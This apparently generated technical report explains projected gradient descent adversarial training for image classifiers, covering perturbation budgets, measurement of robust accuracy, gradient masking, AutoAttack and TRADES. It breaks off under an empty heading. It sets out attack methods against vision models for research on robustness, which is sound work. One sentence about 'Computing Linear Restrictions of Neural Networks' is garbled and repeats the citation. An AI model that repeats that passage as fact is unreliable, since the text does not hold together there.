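# Projected gradient descent adversarial training and robustness to large perturbation budgets on ImageNet

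## Perturbation budgets and how robustness is measured

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each image, within a fixed limit, to make the current model fail, and the model then learns from the altered copy. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT introduced the method in 2017 and obtained lasting robustness on small images. Researchers disputed for years whether it could do the same on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, especially when the limit on alterations is large. Some of the dispute arose from measurement, because two groups could both report "robust accuracy on ImageNet" and mean different quantities.

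### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score, or logit, for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. Most work on robustness uses two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and models usually receive them as crops of 224×224 pixels. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet crop consists of 150,528, or 49 times as many.

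An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that the label GoogLeNet gives an ImageNet photograph can be changed by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

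This section concerns per-example perturbations, which the attacker computes separately for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image. A per-example attacker can also use that pattern, so a model's accuracy against the best per-example attack cannot be higher than its accuracy against the best universal attack under the same limit. Robustness to universal perturbations is therefore easier to achieve, and a score for it is weak evidence of per-example robustness.

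### The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker may alter an image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual rule, which lets the attacker replace an original image x with any valid image z whose distance from x is at most ε. The changes this allows depend on how distance is measured.

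The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels completely white (nine values, each changing by 1), which no ℓ∞ budget in common use would allow.

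Papers write the same ℓ∞ budget in several ways: 8/255, 0.031, or simply "ε = 8" where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The common settings are these:

- On CIFAR-10, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.
- On ImageNet, 4/255 for ℓ∞. The ℓ2 budget varies more. Croce and Hein tested at 3, while Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, used 2.
- In the ImageNet work of 2018 and 2019, often 16/255 for ℓ∞. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked their models at up to this size, and Kurakin and colleagues had already gone that far in 2016.

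In this report, a "large" perturbation budget on ImageNet is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or above. That threshold is twice the usual budget on ImageNet, although it is the usual budget on CIFAR-10.

One can convert between the norms. If every value changes by the full ε, the squared changes add up to ε² times the number of values d, so the longest ℓ2 perturbation that fits inside an ℓ∞ budget has length ε√d. (An actual image may allow slightly less, since a value that is already near black or white has less room to move.)

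| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Pixel values d | √d | Longest ℓ2 perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 150,528 | 388.0 | 6.1 |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 150,528 | 388.0 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 150,528 | 388.0 | 24.3 |

So the standard ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget per pixel value but allows a perturbation three and a half times as long, and 16/255 on ImageNet allows one fourteen times as long. The longer perturbation can look just as faint because it is spread over more pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses the same conversion and shows that it keeps the average signal-to-noise ratio constant as images grow. The length measures how much the attacker can change the image in total.

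### Why the same ε can do more damage in a larger image

A linear classifier shows how that room can matter. Suppose a model separates two classes by computing a score s = w·x + b, with one weight for each pixel value, and predicts the positive class whenever s is above zero. Take an image with a positive score. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers the score fastest by moving each value by ε against the sign of its weight. Each value then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the total drop is

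ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|),

the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average weight has magnitude m, this is ε·m·d, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed. The budget per value has stayed the same, but the drop has grown with the number of values.

As an illustration, suppose every weight has magnitude 0.01 and ε is 8/255. The attacker can then lower the score by about 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 image and by about 47 on an ImageNet crop. Random noise that moves each value up or down by the same 8/255 would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the ImageNet score by only about 0.12.

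The attack succeeds once ε exceeds the original score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an explicit adversarial example for a classifier with b = 0, in which moving every value by twice that ratio reverses the sign of the score without changing its size.

This picture is useful, but it omits, among other things, that the score also grows with the image. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that if weights and pixels keep the same distribution, w·x and the drop an attacker can cause both grow in proportion to d, so the ratio between them stays constant. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, training one linear classifier on 28×28 images and another on the same digits enlarged to 200×200. Both had an error rate of 2.7%.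 To make 99% of the test digits fail, the attacker needed an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about fifty times as many pixels gave the attacker almost no advantage.

A related theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies to all classifiers. Suppose MNIST images are enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, which adds no information. If the ℓ2 budget is also multiplied by b, which keeps the budget per pixel the same, the guaranteed minimum chance of an adversarial example does not change.

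Standard practice also gives neurons with more inputs smaller initial weights, roughly in proportion to 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for a wide class of networks at the start of training, the damage from a small attack therefore grows as √d rather than d. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, it grows by a factor of 7 instead of 49. In their experiments, the dependence on input size persisted after both ordinary and PGD training, but weakened and eventually vanished with stronger regularisation.

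And deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)

A direct test of the linear assumption found that an original image and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle keep its output constant around each training image while still giving different images different labels. Adversarial training tries to exploit this possibility.

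Large inputs do not by themselves make a classifier fragile. Singh and colleagues found that testing their ImageNet models at a higher resolution raised robust accuracy, although a fixed ℓ∞ budget then lets the attacker change more pixels. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls the theory inconclusive for natural images and studies the question experimentally. The linear calculation is best read as a reason why a budget that is harmless on CIFAR-10 might be harmful on ImageNet, not as a prediction of how much worse the effect is.

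### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share that the model classifies correctly under every alteration within the budget. The budget includes the unaltered image, so an image that the model already misclassifies counts as a failure, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

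Clean and robust accuracy both matter, because robust training usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026) complains in *VanillaBench* that papers rarely show how large the drop is, since they omit the accuracy of an ordinary model for comparison. Across 30 robust ImageNet models built for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Bunzel found that clean accuracy averaged 8.5 percentage points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture.

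### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts adversarial examples on another model and tries them on the target. Kannan and colleagues used transfer attacks for their black-box tests, in which the attacker knows nothing about the target and cannot query it. Other black-box attacks query the target and use the scores it returns.

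White-box robustness is the more demanding standard because an attacker who has the model's weights can still run a transfer attack. A model can score high under transfer attacks and very low under white-box attacks. Transfer scores also depend on the source model used to generate the adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues recommend source models trained with multi-step adversarial training, because examples from those models were the most effective in their tests.

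The attacker's goal matters just as much. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and it typically works by raising the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong label, so the attacker lowers the loss on that label instead. The target may be a class picked at random or, in some experiments, the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

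Robustness to random-target attacks is a weaker property than robustness to untargeted attacks, because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, but not vice versa. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds with any of the 999 wrong labels, whereas a random-target attack must produce one particular label, which is often very unlike the true class (a teapot for a photograph of a dog). A model can resist random-target attacks and still fail when the attacker can settle for a similar class. Untargeted attacks do tend to produce similar classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks on pictures of cats mostly get them classified as dogs.

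Some researchers preferred to measure robustness to targeted attacks because ImageNet contains many near-duplicate classes, including a long list of dog breeds. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argued that making a model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much, so they attacked ImageNet models with randomly chosen target classes. Kannan and colleagues followed their approach in both training and testing their defence.

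The advice to use targeted attacks was sound for people who attack models, since hitting a chosen target is more impressive, but it does not carry over to people who defend them. Athalye and colleagues said in the same passage that a defender's harder task is to show robustness to untargeted attacks. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) later raised this point against Kannan and colleagues in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The complaint about dog breeds is fair, but it also applies to clean accuracy, where confusing two breeds counts as an error too. A measure that forgives such confusions, such as top-5 accuracy (the correct label is among the model's five highest scores), addresses the complaint without restricting the attacker to a random target.

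For targeted attacks, some papers report how often the model still gives the correct label, while others report how often the attacker obtains the target label. These rates can add up to less than 100%, because the attack can push an image to some third label. A model can therefore have low accuracy even when the attacker's success rate is low.

### Why every attack gives only an upper bound

Computing robust accuracy exactly would mean checking every permitted alteration of every test image. Croce and colleagues note that this is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers run an attack on the test images and count those the model still classifies correctly. Finding an adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack may miss one that exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the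 true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. Certified methods prove a lower bound, though it is usually far below the true value.

The strength of a PGD attack depends partly on the number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues substantially lowered the accuracy of the model they were testing by raising the number of steps from 20 to 100. But more steps do not help when the gradients do not lead the attack toward adversarial examples. This problem is called gradient masking, and it makes a model look robust even though adversarial examples exist.

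The scale of a model's logits can be enough to make the model appear robust. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but the probability the model assigns to the correct class approaches 100%. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training and for PGD, then becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%, and its robust accuracy appeared to be 79.7% under an untargeted white-box attack with the cross-entropy loss at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. A set of four attacks at the same budget reduced its robust accuracy to 40.2%.

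Masking was common in the early literature. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it; they broke six of those completely and one partially. PGD adversarial training was among the defences that showed no sign of it. They also listed symptoms to look for:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
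- An attack with no limit on the alteration fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Passing these checks is evidence against gradient masking, but not proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient, although some masking shows none of the expected signs.

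### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's battery, AutoAttack, has become the usual way to compare robust models. It needs no tuning by the user, which removes one easy way of running a weak test by accident. Its four parts are:

- **APGD-CE**, an untargeted version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- **APGD-T**, the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This takes the gap between the score of the correct class and that of a target class and divides it by a gap among the model's top scores, so multiplying all the logits by a constant changes nothing. The attack tries nine targets in turn, namely the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.
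- **FAB-T**, which searches for the smallest alteration that carries the image across the boundary into a target class, again for nine targets.
- **Square Attack**, a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after all four attacks. AutoAttack targets the most promising wrong classes one by one to improve the search, but it counts any wrong label as a success, so its result is an untargeted robust accuracy. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model with 63.4% clean accuracy, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, APGD with the logit-ratio loss left 32.0% of 1,000 validation images correct without targets and 27.7% with them. All four attacks together left 27.6% correct, compared with 33.4% in the original report.

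Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. They found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that applies AutoAttack at fixed ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It excludes models whose gradients are zero by design, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. It also displays a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, since this is a symptom of gradient masking.

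AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test. For one CIFAR-10 model (79.3% clean accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.031), the original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack found 18.5%. Running Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one lowered this to 7.4%. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) built a competing set of attacks automatically and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences on RobustBench.

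A different objection is that the benchmark measures the wrong thing. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) trained a simple detector on the frequency spectrum of images and measured how many adversarial examples it missed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack fooled an undefended classifier on every image, but one version of the detector caught all the altered images. The same detector missed about half the images altered by DeepFool, an attack that seeks the smallest change that will fool the classifier. AutoAttack's images also became easier to detect as resolution rose from 32×32 to 128×128, which led Lorenz and colleagues to doubt that CIFAR-10 results apply to larger images.

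This worry is reasonable for anyone who plans to put a detector in front of a deployed classifier, but it is a weaker objection to using AutoAttack to measure worst-case accuracy within a budget. The networks in the study had no adversarial training, so tiny changes were enough to fool them. AutoAttack was also not adapted to evade the detector, as a real adversary's attack presumably would be.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small ℓp perturbations is necessary for safety but not sufficient, and that a good rank does not show that a model is safe to deploy. The ImageNet leaderboard also covers only 4/255, so a model's rank on it does not show how robust the model would be at larger budgets such as 8/255 or 16/255.

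## How projected gradient descent adversarial training works

The most robust models in Croce and Hein's comparison came from variants of PGD adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Many earlier defences targeted particular attacks, and different attacks then defeated them. Mądry and colleagues started with the goal of a low loss on every permitted alteration of an image, then looked for a way to train for it.

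### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images low. PGD adversarial training looks for weights that make the average loss low on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ is the full set of the model's weights.
- x is an image and y its correct label. E is the average over the distribution that produces such pairs; in practice, it is the average over the training set.
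- δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of permitted ones. For an ℓ∞ budget, S contains every δ whose values all lie between −ε and +ε.
- L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.

The inner maximisation attacks the model while its weights stay fixed, and the outer minimisation trains the model against that attack. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald.

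If a model brought this objective close to zero, almost no image would have a permitted alteration that fools it, whatever the attack. But that guarantee depends on finding the true maximum of the inner loss. If training underestimates that maximum, the measured objective can be low even though the model is fragile. Finding the maximum also looks hard, because a deep network's loss has many local peaks as a function of the pixels.

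The perturbation budget also has a natural upper limit. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do well at such budgets.

### One training step

The algorithm approximates the inner maximum with a short PGD attack, then updates the weights. For each batch it does the following:

1. Add random noise to every image, staying within the budget.
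2. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip each value so that it lies within ε of the original and within the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the altered batch, and take an ordinary training step.

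In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest permitted image. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection is the clipping in step 4. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, as in the linear example earlier. This also makes α easier to choose, since the distance moved no longer depends on the scale of the gradient.

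With a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the loss keeps rising with brightness, two steps of size 2 take it to 105 and then 107. A third step would take it to 109, so clipping sets it to 108. If the gradient changed sign, which can happen because all the other values are changing too, the value would decrease. If the original value were 252, the upper limit would be 255, the top of the pixel range.

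The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, is the special case of PGD with one step, no random start and α equal to ε. It would move the same pixel from 100 to 108 in one step. FGSM therefore relies on the gradient at the original image giving the right direction all the way to the edge of the budget, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at every step.

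Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation, which became a serious obstacle on ImageNet. Each image gets a new random start every time it comes up in training, so Mądry and colleagues did not restart the attack several times per batch.

### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Step 6 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum.

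The theorem assumes that the loss is differentiable in the weights for every permitted δ, with a gradient that varies continuously. If only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* treated as fixed even though it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss, so the update in step 6 makes progress on the outer problem.

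Real networks break the assumptions in two ways, both of which they acknowledged. First, common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, so it is not continuously differentiable. They answered that the kinks occupy zero volume and that training should never land exactly on one. Second, PGD finds only local maxima. They answered that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least helps against perturbations in that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack only approximates the maximum, although training seems to work well anyway.

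Six years later, *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) revealed a more serious problem by giving a counterexample to the corollary itself. Even at an optimal adversarial example, a step against the gradient can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, training on only one of them can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both currently zero, and two perturbations of an image give losses of 1 + 2u + v and 1 − u + v. Both losses are 1, so the perturbations tie. If the attack returns the first one, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights to u = −0.2 and v = −0.1. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises from 1 to 1.1. Lowering v alone by 0.1 would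 have reduced both losses to 0.9. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) makes the general point that reducing a model's sensitivity to one adversarial example does not guarantee that it becomes less sensitive to the others.

Exact ties are presumably rare in real networks, but near-ties can cause the same problem if the step is large enough. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The better support for the weight update comes from Mądry and colleagues' experiments, in which the loss on adversarial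 examples fell steadily during training.

### The loss-concentration experiment

The other argument for the method concerns the inner problem. If the loss has many local peaks, a short PGD run might stop at a poor one, and the model would then train on weak adversarial examples.

To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran it until the loss stopped rising, using both normally trained and PGD-trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a tight cluster with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks.

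The runs reached more than one peak. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

From this they conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that relies only on gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher peaks than PGD does. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a scheme only has to be secure against attackers with limited computing time. Isolated higher peaks might still exist, but they expected that gradient methods would not easily find them.

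Ten images are a small sample, and a cluster of similar losses is limited evidence because robust accuracy depends on whether an attack crosses the decision boundary. If a cluster lies near that boundary, some restarts will succeed and others will fail, even though their losses barely differ. The clustering also raises a problem for the argument from Danskin's theorem, since a weight update can be counterproductive when many distant maxima have nearly equal loss.

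### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet) and a version with layers ten times as wide. The training attack took 7 steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. They trained each architecture in three ways and measured accuracy on all 10,000 test images under untargeted white-box attacks at the same budget:

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
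| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The last row shows the main result, 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Accuracy was 46.8% under a 30-step attack that instead used the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one as its loss. Transfer attacks were much weaker. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD examples from an independently trained copy of the network and 86.0% on examples from a normally trained copy.

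The rows for FGSM training show why the multi-step attack mattered. Both networks classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, but misclassified every PGD image. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the narrow range of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise. They found FGSM a reasonable training attack at smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is closer to linear. Later work examined how single-step training can suddenly break down.

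Adversarial training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

### Network size and the MNIST result

Their evidence on network size came mainly from MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on a 0–1 pixel scale. They began with a convolutional network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Even small networks became accurate classifiers with normal training, but the smallest ones predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

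This collapse makes sense under the min-max objective. No perturbation can change a constant prediction, so on ten balanced classes its robust accuracy is 10%, the same as its clean accuracy. A network too small to separate the classes with the required margin may be unable to achieve a lower worst-case loss than a constant prediction does. Larger networks did not collapse, and their worst-case loss kept falling as network size increased.

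The benefit of network size was less striking on CIFAR-10. The narrow network did not collapse, and widening it raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 7.9 points but robust accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1.

The full-size MNIST network reached much higher robust accuracy than any CIFAR-10 model of the time. Its training used a 40-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.01. The network had 98.8% accuracy on clean images. Under untargeted white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% against FGSM, 93.2% against a single 40-step PGD run, and 89.3% against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. A normally trained network of the same design had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM.

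A budget of 0.3 is about 77/255, far above the 16/255 that later proved so difficult on ImageNet. But large perturbations are easier to resist on MNIST because its digits are mostly black or white. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters in effect compared each pixel with a threshold, so a dark pixel that stayed below the threshold after the attacker brightened it had no effect on later layers. Photographs are full of intermediate values, so this method doesn't work on them, and the MNIST figure is a poor guide to the effect of a large budget on ImageNet.

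(Thresholds alone did not suffice. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.)

They also plotted accuracy against PGD at budgets other than the training value. At smaller budgets, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were at least as accurate as at the training budget. The MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3, which fits the threshold explanation, since the protection disappears once the attacker can push pixels past the threshold. They reported no such drop for CIFAR-10 just past 8/255. Training at one budget thus covers all smaller budgets but doesn't ensure robustness at larger ones.

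### What later attacks did to the conjecture

Mądry and colleagues released their models and invited others to attack them, which gave the conjecture an unusually public test. On their MNIST leaderboard, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a single 100-step PGD run left 92.52% of test images correct, and 50 random restarts lowered this to 89.62%. The best attack submitted before the challenge closed in 2022 left 88.00%, so several years of new attacks reduced accuracy further, but by less than the restarts had.

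The robust accuracy of the released CIFAR-10 model, which has 87.14% clean accuracy, fell somewhat further. At 8/255, it was 47.04% under PGD. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) reduced it to 44.03% with the MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, and AutoAttack gave 44.04% a year later.

MultiTargeted is a form of PGD. Like APGD-T in AutoAttack, it tries the wrong classes one at a time, but its loss is the target class's logit minus the correct class's. Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a one-number image and a linear classifier with three classes. Lowering the number far enough causes a mistake, while raising it increases the loss but never reaches the decision boundary. Ordinary PGD moves in whichever direction increases the loss at its random starting point, so two restarts succeed only 75% of the time, whereas attacking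 each wrong class in turn always succeeds.

Step size also mattered. APGD-CE, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but adjusts its step size, alone lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.75%, most of the drop achieved by the full AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual fixed-step settings were suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tried over a year. With careful tuning, plain PGD lowered the MNIST model's accuracy to 88.21%, a slightly stronger attack than MultiTargeted.

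For the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained, the conjecture was roughly right, and the original estimates were too high by three points or less. However, the black-box Square Attack lowered the MNIST model's accuracy more than APGD-CE did, to 88.56% compared with 90.57%. This hints at mild gradient masking, which the threshold filters may well have caused.

The conjecture held up much less well as a general claim about PGD. One CIFAR-10 defence with 93.5% clean accuracy kept 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE at 8/255, but 0% under AutoAttack. Resisting PGD is good evidence of robustness only where there is no gradient masking. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) similarly found that no single loss was reliable across models, and that switching between losses within one run gave a stronger attack than the corresponding single-loss runs.

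The cross-entropy loss has a deeper flaw, which Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Raising the loss doesn't always produce a wrong label. In a model with 1,000 classes, one perturbation might spread the probability almost evenly, leaving the correct class barely ahead at about 0.001. Another might split it between two classes, leaving the correct one just behind at slightly under 0.5. The first has a loss of 6.9 and the second only about 0.7, but only the second causes a misclassification. An attacker who perfectly maximises the cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the adversarial example. With ten classes, the first loss would be only 2.3, so the potential mismatch grows with the number of classes.

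The flaw also affects training, since the model may be learning from images that are not its worst cases. Robey and colleagues replaced the training attack with one that targets each wrong class, much like MultiTargeted. On CIFAR-10, their models avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy late in training, and were about as robust as models trained with standard methods. The comparable robustness suggests that the flawed attack loss was not what kept robust accuracy low on this ten-class dataset.

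### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced TRADES, the best-known variant of the method, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into the share of images that the model misclassifies without any attack and the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

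The two parts can conflict. In their example, the data lie on a line divided into stripes of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has clean and robust errors of 50%, so its robust error is lower even though it is no better than chance on clean data.

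TRADES gives each part its own term in the objective:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output on the original image, and x′ ranges over all images within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on original images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the original and altered images, whether or not either output is correct. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. PGD still finds x′, but it starts from a tiny random shift because the difference between the two outputs is smallest at the original image, so the gradient there is zero.

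Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, under 20-step untargeted white-box PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first increase gives up about 4 points of clean accuracy for 18 points of robustness. The second gives up 5 for only 6.

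With a wide ResNet and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under the same attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for ordinary PGD training. AutoAttack later lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES to 53.1%. The PGD-trained model lost a similar amount, so TRADES kept a lead of about 9 points.

Because the second term never uses the correct label, training can also use unlabelled images. Adding training data, labelled or not, soon became a main way to raise robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the leading CIFAR-10 model was trained with additional data and had 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Later models have scored well above that.

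## Making adversarial training run on ImageNet

PGD training was slow even on small images. Mądry and colleagues' wide network took about four days to train on CIFAR-10 with a single GPU. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, about 26 times as many as CIFAR-10, and for the first few years only groups with dozens of GPUs could try PGD training on it.

### What each attack step costs

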